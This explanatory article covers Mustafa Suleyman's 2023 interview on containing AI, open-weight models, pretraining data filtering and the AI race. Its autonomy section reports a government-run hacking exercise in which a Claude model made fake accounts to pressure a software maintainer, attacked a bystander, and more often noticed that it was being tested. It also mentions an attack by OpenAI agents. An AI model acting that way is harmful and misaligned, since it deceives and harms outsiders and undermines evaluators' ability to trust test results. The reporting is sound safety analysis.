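# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 80,000 Hours interview on containing and regulating AI

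## What was the interview about, and what did Suleyman mean by containment?

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became head of Microsoft AI. On 1 September 2023, when he was running the start-up Inflection AI, the 80,000 Hours Podcast released an hour-long interview with him about how societies might keep control of artificial intelligence, a task he calls containment. The episode, Wiblin and Harris's *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (2023), came out a few days before his book *The Coming Wave*, and much of the conversation tests its ideas.

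Suleyman came to AI from policy work. According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours transcript, he dropped out of Oxford to help start the Muslim Youth Helpline, a counselling service, and worked on human rights policy with the Mayor of London. He then founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a childhood friend, and Shane Legg. Google bought the company in 2014. Suleyman led its applied work until 2019, when he moved to a policy job at the parent company. He left in 2022 to start Inflection with Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn. By the time of the interview, Inflection had raised more than a billion dollars, offered a chatbot called Pi, and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, which prompted the interviewer's hardest question.

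The interviewer was Rob Wiblin, head of research at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. Many of his listeners already worried about AI. Suleyman was on a book tour and could spare only an hour, so Wiblin kept to subjects where Suleyman's ten years at DeepMind might be useful, and to whether Inflection was making the dangers worse. The interview was rushed, and Wiblin did not follow up on several answers that needed it. He remarked at the end on how fast he had been talking.

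The interview took place when AI regulation had suddenly become a political issue and hardly any rules existed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Wiblin described himself as "super blown away" by the improvement over its predecessor. In July, Meta let anyone download its model Llama 2, and seven American companies, including Inflection, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The British government was preparing an international AI safety summit for the autumn.

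### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. The book's first premise is that almost every basic technology has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread everywhere. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024) gives the example of the printing press. Europe had one in the 1440s and around 1,000 half a century later. Suleyman calls nuclear weapons a partial and uneasy exception at best. He acknowledges that states have used them only in 1945 and hold far fewer than in the 1980s, but he points to the thousands of warheads still deployed and a long record of accidents.

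Suleyman and Bhaskar put AI and synthetic biology, which is the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones, at the centre of the coming wave. They name four features that make these technologies harder to control than earlier ones: they have uses in every field, they improve very quickly, they let a small actor do disproportionate damage, and they increasingly work without people. The book's example is a DNA printer that costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and fits on a garage bench. In the opening chapter, Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor said that one person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people", but the chapter includes no calculation to support that figure.

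Governments and companies will keep building the technology anyway, because rivalry between states, the prospect of huge profits and an open research culture all push them to. The state, whose job is to keep order, will therefore face new kinds of violence, floods of false information and lost jobs at once. Small groups with state-like powers could cause catastrophe if it does too little, and it may end up watching everyone all the time if it does too much. Suleyman and Bhaskar don't see refusing the technology as a way out, since they expect no state or company to give it up alone and hold that societies which stop developing technology tend to collapse. That leaves the "narrow path", a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and constant surveillance.

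The historical premise is weaker than it looks. People call a technology foundational because it spread, so a list of foundational technologies will leave out inventions that stayed rare. Mitcham and Fuchs add in *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review, that professional historians would find the wave metaphor simplistic. Neither point much weakens the narrower claim about AI, where falling costs and strong incentives are clear without any law of history.

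### What containment means

The book's glossary defines containment as the ability "to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". A later chapter, reproduced for the publisher in Rowe's (2025) *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, extends this definition to every stage of development and use, and includes the power to stop a technology from spreading in the first place. The chapter also covers unintended effects. Refrigerator makers did not set out to damage the ozone layer, and Thomas Edison, who invented the phonograph to record people's thoughts, was dismayed when most buyers wanted music.

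Elsewhere the opening chapter describes containment as an "interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms". This does not quite match the description of containment as control over a technology, because a government could set up mechanisms such as audits and licences and still lack control. Much of the disagreement about whether containment is possible comes from people switching between these two meanings.

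In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) argues for containing technology through guardrails at many levels, strong enough to stop a runaway catastrophe. He rejects the everyday sense of containment, a "magic box" into which someone seals a technology, except in extreme cases such as rogue malware or an engineered pathogen. His model is civil aviation. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an interview from the week of the book's launch, he attributed the safety of aircraft to a very strict licensing regime. Containing AI would therefore depend mainly on how a whole society governs the technology, with locking up individual systems only a small part of it.

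In the 2024 essay, Suleyman wrote that containment aims to keep the technology safe and controlled. It does not mean halting the technology. He also distinguished it from the Cold War policy of the same name, George Kennan's plan for limiting Soviet expansion. But a society that has contained a technology must be able to shut it down if necessary. Suleyman wants society to have that ability but does not want anyone to use it now, and his definition does not specify what would justify using it.

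Suleyman gives nine questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain, and the answers for AI are mostly discouraging. AI has countless uses, whereas a nuclear weapon has one. It consists largely of software, it is getting cheaper, it can increasingly run without people, and the country that leads in it gains a great deal. Governments could ban CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes were ready, but AI has no obvious substitute. The only encouraging answer is that making chips takes specialised machines, materials and knowledge that only a few places have, which helps containment for a while.

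### The ten-part agenda

The book ends with ten steps, which 80,000 Hours lists in the summary it posted with the episode. They are grouped below by who would mainly have to act, though audits and chip controls need companies as well as governments.

| Who must act | Step | Treatment in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 1. An Apollo programme for technical AI safety | Brief: Wiblin asked what Inflection would contribute |
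| Engineers | 4. Critics who help to build AI models | Indirect: Suleyman said that people who care about safety have to build |
| Companies | 5. Motives other than profit | Discussed through DeepMind's failed attempts at independent governance |
| Companies | 8. A self-critical culture in AI laboratories | Brief: companies should tell each other about security flaws |
| Governments | 2. Audits of what models can do | Discussed, with audits of model size first on his list for legislation |
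| Governments | 3. Buying time through hardware choke points | Partly discussed, as American limits on chip exports to China |
| Governments | 6. Far better understanding of AI in government | Regulation discussed, officials' own expertise hardly at all |
| Governments | 7. Treaties against the spread of the most dangerous abilities | Passed over |
| The public | 9. A mass movement that demands controls | Passed over |
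| Everyone | 10. A new, fairly stable balance, without too much reliance on delay | Passed over |

The tenth item is 80,000 Hours' own interpretation. In the book, the last step is coherence, which the P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* paraphrases as a requirement that each measure reinforce the others. That makes the gaps in the conversation more serious. Wiblin and Suleyman spent most of their policy discussion on what American and British companies and governments could do soon, and neither brought up treaties. A British or American audit rule does nothing about a model trained in a country outside the arrangement. Suleyman did say that people must learn to sit down with those they fundamentally disagree with, including China, but he offered no proposal for doing so.

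### Whether containment is possible

Suleyman and Bhaskar called their first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and their thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The P2P Foundation summary mentions past efforts to hold back the printing press and the crossbow, and attempts by Tokugawa Japan and eighteenth-century China to keep foreign technology out, none of which worked in the long run.

Reviewers mostly agreed with Suleyman about the problem but doubted his solutions. Shapiro (2023), a Yale professor of law and philosophy, complained in *The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman review*, written for *The Guardian*, that the proposals lack incentives and enforcement. For instance, Suleyman suggests that AI companies spend a fifth of their research budgets on safety, but doesn't explain why a company in a hurry to sell its product would do so. He wants a treaty against proliferation, but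 doesn't say how anyone would enforce it. He also favours a ban on AI in political advertising, which Shapiro thinks would violate the free-speech protections in the First Amendment to the US constitution.

The complaint about incentives is the most damaging of these. Suleyman concedes that regulation offers no alternative to the money on offer and that containment needs "a completely new set of incentives for all parties", so he recognizes the problem but has not solved it. The constitutional objection is narrower. It applies to a law, but Suleyman also suggested to Wiblin that large providers should forbid electioneering in their own terms of service, which the First Amendment does not prevent.

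Shapiro also thought that Suleyman might be too gloomy. AI research has stalled before, in "winters" when funding dried up, and another would give societies time to adapt. None has come in the three years since. His other example, gene editing, holds up better. A Chinese scientist who revealed in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls went to prison for three years, and Shapiro knew of no similar case afterwards. Law and disgust can evidently hold back a technique that people are able to use. But editing embryos offers little power to states or money to companies, so by Suleyman's own nine questions it is much easier to contain than AI.

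Mitcham and Fuchs called many of the ten steps naive. They singled out the comparison with the Apollo programme, borrowing the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and raising people out of poverty. The moon landing was a very hard engineering task with a clear end. They argued that AI safety resembles reducing poverty, because the people involved disagree about the goal and no one can declare the job done. They also questioned who the book means by "we". Suleyman admits that no existing body could act for humanity, and answers that people should build one.

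Reviewing *The Coming Wave*, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), who work for the US Army, judged Suleyman right about the problem but wrong to rely on the nation-state to solve it. They argued that no single state can contain Chinese or American advances if almost anyone can use them, and that cooperation would require states to give up some sovereignty. Suleyman's seventh step does call for treaties, so the criticism is partly about emphasis. But because he sees rivalry between states as a main force behind the wave, he should explain why those same states would cooperate.

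The book argues that containment must be possible because the alternative is so bad. That is a reason to try, but not evidence that trying will work. Suleyman and Bhaskar largely concede this, writing that no one yet has a plan and that they would love someone to show that containment is easy. A modest version is achievable, since licensing did make aircraft safe, but whether it is enough depends on the harm. Controls that stop most false information or fraud are worth having because the damage builds up gradually. But a control that works nearly every time may still be inadequate against a pathogen if a single release could kill on the scale the book fears.

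### Misuse and autonomy

Wiblin first asked about a tension he saw between two of Suleyman's public statements. Suleyman had said that an AI model might run an online business with minor human oversight within two years, and also that developers would not need to slow down for about ten years. Suleyman answered by distinguishing a model that is dangerous in itself from one that helps dangerous people, and most of his later answers rely on this distinction.

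Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI model for bad ends. Suleyman's main example is a chatbot that coaches someone through making a chemical or biological weapon, including where to find the tools and what to do when the laboratory work goes wrong. Autonomy is a system's ability to set goals and act on them without human oversight. Suleyman treated misuse as the near-term problem and put autonomy about a decade away, a figure he used loosely to mean "medium term". Despite his generally calm tone, he also gave a "nontrivial" probability to some kind of existential threat within the decade.

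He said two kinds of design would bring the later danger closer. One is a model built to choose its own goals and tools. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which a system rewrites its own code or retrains itself so that each version helps build a better one. He told Wiblin that Inflection was working on neither.

If Suleyman is right, training a much larger chatbot is safe in itself, and the risk depends on who gets hold of it. That is why he objected to publishing every future model for anyone to download.

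Suleyman also emphasized misuse partly for tactical reasons. He told Wiblin that talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off for years, while national security officials listened when he spoke of hostile groups and threats to the state. Near the end, Wiblin asked whether misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend, was urgent even if it was ten years away. Suleyman immediately agreed that it was, said the field needed ten times as many people, and explained that he had been talking about how to raise such issues in public. The little time he spent on misalignment in the interview is therefore not a good measure of how much he worried about it.

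The two dangers also overlap more than the conversation suggests. An AI agent that can run a business can also run a fraud, and the less supervision it needs, the more frauds one person can run. Some harm fits neither category. Suleyman and Bhaskar also worry about people who are "unintentionally dangerous", such as a well-meaning amateur with a DNA printer.

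## Should the most powerful models be published for anyone to download?

In 2023 Suleyman wrote on Twitter that "naive open source", left unchecked, would "almost certainly cause catastrophe" in 20 years' time. He meant what researchers now usually call open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once a company publishes them, anyone with the right hardware can run the model, modify it and pass it on.

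The idea made Suleyman unpopular with many programmers. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries accused him of wanting to outlaw advanced open-source AI so that nobody could compete with his company, Inflection. Suleyman told Wiblin that he had taken "a lot of heat" but still thought he was right.

### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman's argument starts from the central fear of his book, that AI will give small groups powers that only states used to have. In the 80,000 Hours interview he compared this with social media, which gave anyone the reach of a newspaper without the accountability. He expected AI to extend people's power to act in the same way. A model that can operate other software, persuade people and direct other AI systems would let one person do the work of an organisation, and each generation of models would be better at this than the last.

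Publishing such a model is also irreversible. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block a user or fix a fault, but as Wiblin pointed out, it gives up that control once it publishes the weights.

Suleyman did not think the models of 2023 were capable enough for publishing them to matter. He worried about models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" beyond them, or 100 to 10,000 times larger. If such models can give an individual state-like power, and nobody can take them back once they are published, companies have to stop publishing everything before they build models that large.

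Suleyman's dates don't fit together. He told Wiblin that companies would be training models 1,000 times larger within three years. That size is in the middle of the range he considered dangerous, and companies would have reached it in 2026. In the tweet, he gave 20 years. Three months after the interview, at a conference covered in Newcomer's *Cerebral Valley* (2023), he said open source might become concerning in perhaps a decade. Then at Davos in early 2024, according to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said that AI able to run a small business would be cheap and widely available before 2030, possibly as open source. Perhaps he meant 20 years as the point by which catastrophe would be nearly certain, with the risk starting much earlier. But he never said so, and "20 years" suggests plenty of time.

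Size also turned out to be a poor measure of danger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many. Yet Kimi scores 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Suleyman told Wiblin that developers could already match GPT-3 with models about a hundredth of its size, and he expected the trend to continue for three to five years. A rule that restricted publication by size alone would have missed Kimi, so any limit has to depend on what a model can do.

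### What he conceded

Suleyman didn't want Llama 2 withdrawn. He thought Meta's release had not materially increased the risk of any catastrophe, and that it was good to have such models available. Much of the dangerous knowledge was already on the web, so he focused on what new risk a release would add. He agreed that openness had been "the engine of progress". He admitted to "a total conflict of interest", since he had raised a lot of money to build closed models, and hoped other people would make the argument too. Wiblin replied that he didn't run an AI company and agreed with him.

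Suleyman had no answer for how to enforce limits on open source. Someone had compared restricting it to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, and he called this "absolutely spot on". He wanted a conversation about limits but had no specific limit to propose.

Asking what risk each release adds is sensible, but if people compare every new model only with the ones already available, they can allow a long series of small steps that add up to a large change. Wiblin's argument from precedent partly deals with this. He agreed that current models were mostly a nuisance, useful for scams at worst, but worried that a norm that companies must publish everything might be hard to break by the time a model could really help with a bioweapon. He therefore wanted some restrictions to start early. Suleyman called this "totally correct", but by November he was telling Newcomer's audience that there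 was no reason to interrupt what was happening in open source.

Meta did not keep to this precedent. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced in July 2025 that the company would have to be more selective about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released its Muse Spark model only as a service on its own servers. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of a model that scores 141 on Epoch's index, and two days later it released GPT-5, which scores 150, without publishing its weights. OpenAI's approach is close to what Suleyman wanted, which was for open models to continue but for the strongest to be held back. But these were decisions by individual companies, and several Chinese developers continued to publish their best models.

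Later in the interview, Suleyman gave a reason for openness that is in some tension with his warning. He said the easiest way to persuade people that AI matters is to open-source models and let people discover the models' limits and abilities for themselves. He had argued with sceptics about theory for years, and now they could try a chatbot. But people can learn most of this from a chatbot on a company's website, which the company can still switch off.

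### The case against concentrated power

The best-known opponent of restrictions was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*, Love (2023) reported that he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would protect their own companies. LeCun thought it would be a catastrophe if a small number of American and Chinese firms controlled AI, and with it everything people read and see.

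LeCun explained the reasoning at Davos in 2024, in the same World Economic Forum programme as Suleyman. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and he argued that there have to be many different assistants because no single company can represent every language, culture and set of values. Most groups that would want their own model can't afford to train one from scratch, so they need a free model to build on. Asked about bad actors, he accepted that they would get open models too, but said the answer was to keep moving faster than they do, so that countermeasures are always better than attacks. He mentioned Meta's own use of AI against disinformation and terrorist propaganda.

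*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against restricting models, raises the opposite concern to Suleyman's. It argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful and companies keep it closed, only people rich enough to train a model or unscrupulous enough to steal one will have full access. Those groups could become more powerful than any state.

Suleyman accepted much of this. He told Wiblin that centralised power carries a different threat, authoritarianism, which is "equally bad". In the same answer he called the spread of power the "primary" threat, and it is hard to see how both can be true. If the two dangers are equal, he needs a reason to think that concentrated power is easier to control. A reasonable one is that a government can inspect five companies but can't inspect everyone who has downloaded a file. That argument holds only if governments do inspect the companies,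 and Suleyman's own attempts to put DeepMind under outside oversight had failed.

LeCun's point about culture is a good argument for having open models, but a weak one for publishing the newest model immediately, because an assistant in Welsh or Swahili can run on last year's technology. The essay's worry is harder to answer, because whoever has the newest model also has the advantage.

The disagreement about bad actors depends on whether AI helps defenders or attackers more. Meta controls its own platform and can update its filters whenever it likes, but a hospital with old software can't. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that David Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI will probably favour attackers in the short term because automated defences aren't reliable yet.

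Jeffries makes a related argument from software security. The best encryption methods are public, because more mathematicians can then find their flaws. This is true of flaws in the tool itself, but the argument barely applies to harm from a tool that is working properly, such as an AI model that writes a good phishing email, because there is no bug to fix.

### Can a developer make an open model safe?

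Wiblin first said it was trivial to strip the safety training out of a published model. Suleyman replied that it was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise. Wiblin gave way, but he shouldn't have. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports that safety behaviour that developers add after the main training can be fragile, because it often hides a model's abilities without removing them.

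Suleyman's other suggestion has held up much better. He thought developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, and that it would then be hard to put back, though he was "not 100% sure".

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data, while the others were trained after documents related to biological threats had been removed. A program searched every document for terms from a list and removed any document containing at least two. A milder version, used late in training, instead sent those documents to a small classifier that judged their content. The strictest filter removed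 8 to 9 per cent of documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with harmless biology questions that overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. The standard multiple-choice test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. So they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and also ran a version without a list of choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but were as good as the unfiltered model at unrelated subjects.

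The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

One large gap was that a filtered model could still make good use of a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave it one. An additional safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. The researchers note that someone who can find the passage with a search engine could also read it themselves, so the model may not add much. I expect this to be less true of the laboratory coaching that worried Suleyman, where the help lies in applying the knowledge, but a test of factual recall can't show whether that's right.

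Later work points the same way, though it used small models and mostly tested medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), filtering individual tokens made training about 7,000 times less efficient at producing medical ability in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with model size. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training a model against medical text while it was still learning everything else. Retraining that model to match an unfiltered model on medical text took over 20 times as much data as retraining a model whose training data had only been filtered.

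It is less clear whether this works for models trained on biological data such as protein sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes Evo 2, a genetics model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data. Other researchers improved some of its risky abilities by training it on the excluded genomes, but nobody knows how capable it would have been without the filter.

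So Suleyman was right that developers can make an open model much safer in at least one area. But they have to choose to, and O'Brien and colleagues found that the large companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how well it worked. Filtering also suits knowledge that most users never need. It would be much harder to remove the ability to attack computers from a model that people want for programming, because the two skills overlap heavily.

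### The gap between open and closed models

Suleyman was "pretty confident" that open models would stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. His forecast was badly wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the average gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber abilities. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to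 ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Semafor also suggested, based on Suleyman's recent criticism of distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one), that if distilled models do well at specific tasks but poorly across a wide range, open models built this way are further behind than they look.

Even ten months is less than half of his lower figure. If the gap were two or three years, a government could watch what people did with a closed model before deciding whether an open equivalent was acceptable. It would have to test models and agree on rules much faster than governments usually do if the gap were only four to ten months. Withholding the strongest models still gives a little time to fix the weaknesses they reveal.

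An American law against publishing powerful models would not stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. Suleyman expected American security officials to turn against open source because it handed strategic technology to China. Three years later, the open model that leads Epoch's cyber ranking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Misuse so far

Criminals and spies are already using open models. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) described attackers who use AI agents to break into organisations in many sectors. Martin reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. The agency attributed their low cost to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models that companies run as a service.

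Because of that "or", and because the NCSC gave no breakdown, we can't tell how many of the attacks depended on open models. Closed models can clearly be abused too. In November 2025 Anthropic, which doesn't publish its weights, disrupted a largely autonomous espionage campaign by users of its own model. The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses with tools they could have had anyway, and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attacks fall some way short of the state-like power Suleyman warned about, and they involved no biological or chemical weapons.

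Tests suggest that downloadable models are still getting better at hacking. Lawfare cited an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured cyber tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting new weaknesses. By October, Epoch AI's researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. If criminals start doing the same, Firefox's developers can get fixes to users sooner, but Z.ai can't take back the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

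## Could Suleyman justify joining a race that he feared?

*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, argues that societies should find ways of "buying time, slowing down, giving space for more work on the answers". Yet Suleyman was talking about Inflection training a language model 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-4 within 18 months. Several of Wiblin's listeners had noticed the tension, so Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was speeding up the race towards the abilities he feared.

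Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't joining the race he feared. He thought the danger came from the spread of powerful models, not their existence, and that a bigger chatbot was safe to train if it couldn't act on its own or improve itself. He expected other companies to build such models whatever his company, Inflection, did. He argued that by building them too, he could influence the rules and learn how to make models safe, and he promised to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when it became necessary.

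One listener, replying online, called this a weak answer to a critical question and was surprised that Wiblin hadn't followed up. Wiblin said he had been short of time and that he sometimes has to trust the audience to decide whether an answer is convincing.

### Is a bigger chatbot safe to build?

The same listener objected that a company also spreads power when it sells access to a model through an API, a connection that lets other people's software use it. This is a better criticism of OpenAI than of Inflection, which didn't offer its model that way. A company can also cut off an API customer, though some criminals get around this by buying access from illegal resellers.

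A bigger problem for Suleyman is that other developers catch up quickly. Open-weight models are now less than a year behind the best closed ones, so if a leading company trains a new model, someone else will probably release a comparable one for free before governments have decided how to respond. That makes it hard to treat the model's existence as harmless and only its spread as dangerous.

Suleyman also dismissed the idea that a model might deceive people and get "out of the box". He called this anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it were a person. He was probably right that just training larger versions of 2023's chatbots would not cause a catastrophe. But developers build agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, from the same technology as chatbots. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), improvements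 in Anthropic's Claude chatbot led to better coding agents, which led to better autonomous agents. Even if Inflection declined to build agents, a much better chatbot would still have provided most of what was needed to build one.

He gave Wiblin another reason for not worrying about size, which was that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) improves with each tenfold increase in training compute. People had said that models like GPT-3 would always be racist and toxic, but developers then found larger models easier to control. That was good evidence about what chatbots say, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do with internet access and a difficult task.

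### Two years for a business, ten for loss of control

The argument about chatbots depends on autonomy being far away, which is in tension with Suleyman's two-year forecast for a model that could run a business. He calls his test for this the Modern Turing Test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Suleyman would instead give an AI model $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million in a few months. It would have to think of a product, get it manufactured, negotiate the price and find a company to ship it.

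The "minor human oversight" he allowed for meant that a person would still register the company and look after the bank account. That fits his forecast that developers had a decade before they needed to slow down, if that person is in control. But the jobs he left to the human are mostly paperwork, which involves little supervision.

One success on the test would also prove little, because anyone can bet $100,000 on a long shot and occasionally win $1 million. A proper trial would need many attempts and a comparison with human entrepreneurs.

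Two years later, Suleyman still expected agents to pass the test in about two years, by about 2027, according to notes on *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a podcast he recorded in December 2025.

His forecast for autonomy was wrong in the other direction. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. Its researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that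 such an attack would be harmful.

People had set the exercise, so the model did not choose its overall goal, but it did choose to attack a bystander. It also created fake accounts, which is deception in the ordinary sense, whatever is going on inside the model. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much safer they would be outside a test. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) also mentions a real attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

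Recursive self-improvement has also come closer. In December 2025, according to Dataconomy, Suleyman saw no evidence of self-improving or autonomous systems and thought such abilities might emerge in five to ten years. By June 2026, Anthropic was warning that AI systems might soon design and train their successors without human involvement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has published a statement in which senior figures at several laboratories say the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith, 2026) reports that in November Suleyman himself called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability.

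No company has said that its models now do this without people. But agents began attacking outsiders less than three years into Suleyman's decade. Wiblin's last question, whether misalignment was urgent even if it was ten years off, therefore deserved more time than they had to discuss it. Suleyman agreed that it was urgent, but he had just defended a plan that might leave less time for research on it.

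### Would other companies have built the models anyway?

Suleyman told Wiblin that staying out "certainly doesn't reduce the likelihood that these models get developed". He said governments wanted the technology for strategic reasons, researchers wanted to publish, and companies expected large profits. His argument is plausible, but Wiblin had asked about speed. Another well-funded company can bring a dangerous model forward by a few months even if someone else would have built it anyway, and those months matter to someone who wants to gain time.

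Holden Karnofsky has made a more careful version of the argument. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a large stake in the answer. In July 2025 he told Wiblin that joining a race would be wrong if every company secretly wanted to slow down and kept going only because of the others. He compared that situation to littering. He didn't think it described AI, because too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He thought that if Anthropic left, its competitors would be delighted and find it easier to recruit.

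Karnofsky expected AI development to slow slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, because fewer talented people would be working on the technology. But he thought the loss of safety work would outweigh the slowdown. Suleyman never made this kind of estimate for Inflection.

The listener who criticised Suleyman's answer thought a chief executive who wanted to reduce extinction risk would at least try to get the four or five leading companies to slow down together. Suleyman did not tell Wiblin whether he had tried. He later told Herrera that he and the heads of other laboratories had been discussing safety and the pace of development for years.

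By September 2026 several of those companies were openly asking for a slowdown. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk among those calling for one. The statement Clark published asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. If these calls are sincere, the race is closer to Karnofsky's littering case than he believed in 2025, and the listener was right that coordination deserved a serious attempt.

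It would still have been difficult. AI executives have said they would need the government's consent to avoid breaking competition law, and President Trump dismissed the warnings. Nobody has explained how the companies would check on each other. In September Suleyman said that "now's the time for coordination", by which he meant telling responsible outsiders what models can do. He wouldn't say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

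Wiblin told Suleyman that he understood from a Vox article that Anthropic was trying to lead from second place, training or releasing a powerful model only after somebody else had done so. Suleyman replied flatly that Anthropic was trying to be first to train at scale. He was also sceptical of a recent statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company wasn't training GPT-5. He gave no evidence about Anthropic, and Wiblin said he would check. By 2025 Karnofsky was openly arguing that Anthropic should care a lot about staying at the frontier. Suleyman's suspicion supports his view that others would build the models anyway, but it also gives listeners a reason to doubt his promise to step back.

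### What Inflection planned and what it trained

To show that Inflection was more open than its rivals, Suleyman told Wiblin that it was using 6,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and would have 22,000 by December 2023. He invited people to work out what the company could train with them.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision that was then usual for training. In practice a large cluster manages perhaps 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds. The whole cluster would therefore have done:

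22,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.58 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations

This is nearly 7 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Suleyman also told Wiblin that GPT-4 had taken 5 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, which would make the run about 33 times as large as GPT-3.5's. OpenAI has not confirmed either figure.

So the lower end of Inflection's range was realistic. A run 10 times larger than GPT-4 would have taken about nine months. A run 100 times larger would have taken more than seven years on the same chips. Using 8-bit arithmetic would at best have halved that time, so the upper end was still unrealistic. There may have been some confusion about the baseline. The written summary of the episode compares the planned run with ChatGPT, which launched on GPT-3.5, and on that basis 33 times is comfortably within the range. But Suleyman himself said "100x larger than the current frontier models".

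His delivery schedule doesn't add up either. He said Inflection was adding 1,000 to 2,000 chips a month, which would have brought it to between 10,000 and 14,000 by the end of December. To reach 22,000, it would have needed a much larger delivery.

Inflection never trained anything on the scale he described. In November 2023 it announced Inflection-2, trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half the estimate for GPT-4. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5 and said it came close to GPT-4's performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. Later that month Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of their staff. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. The rest of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

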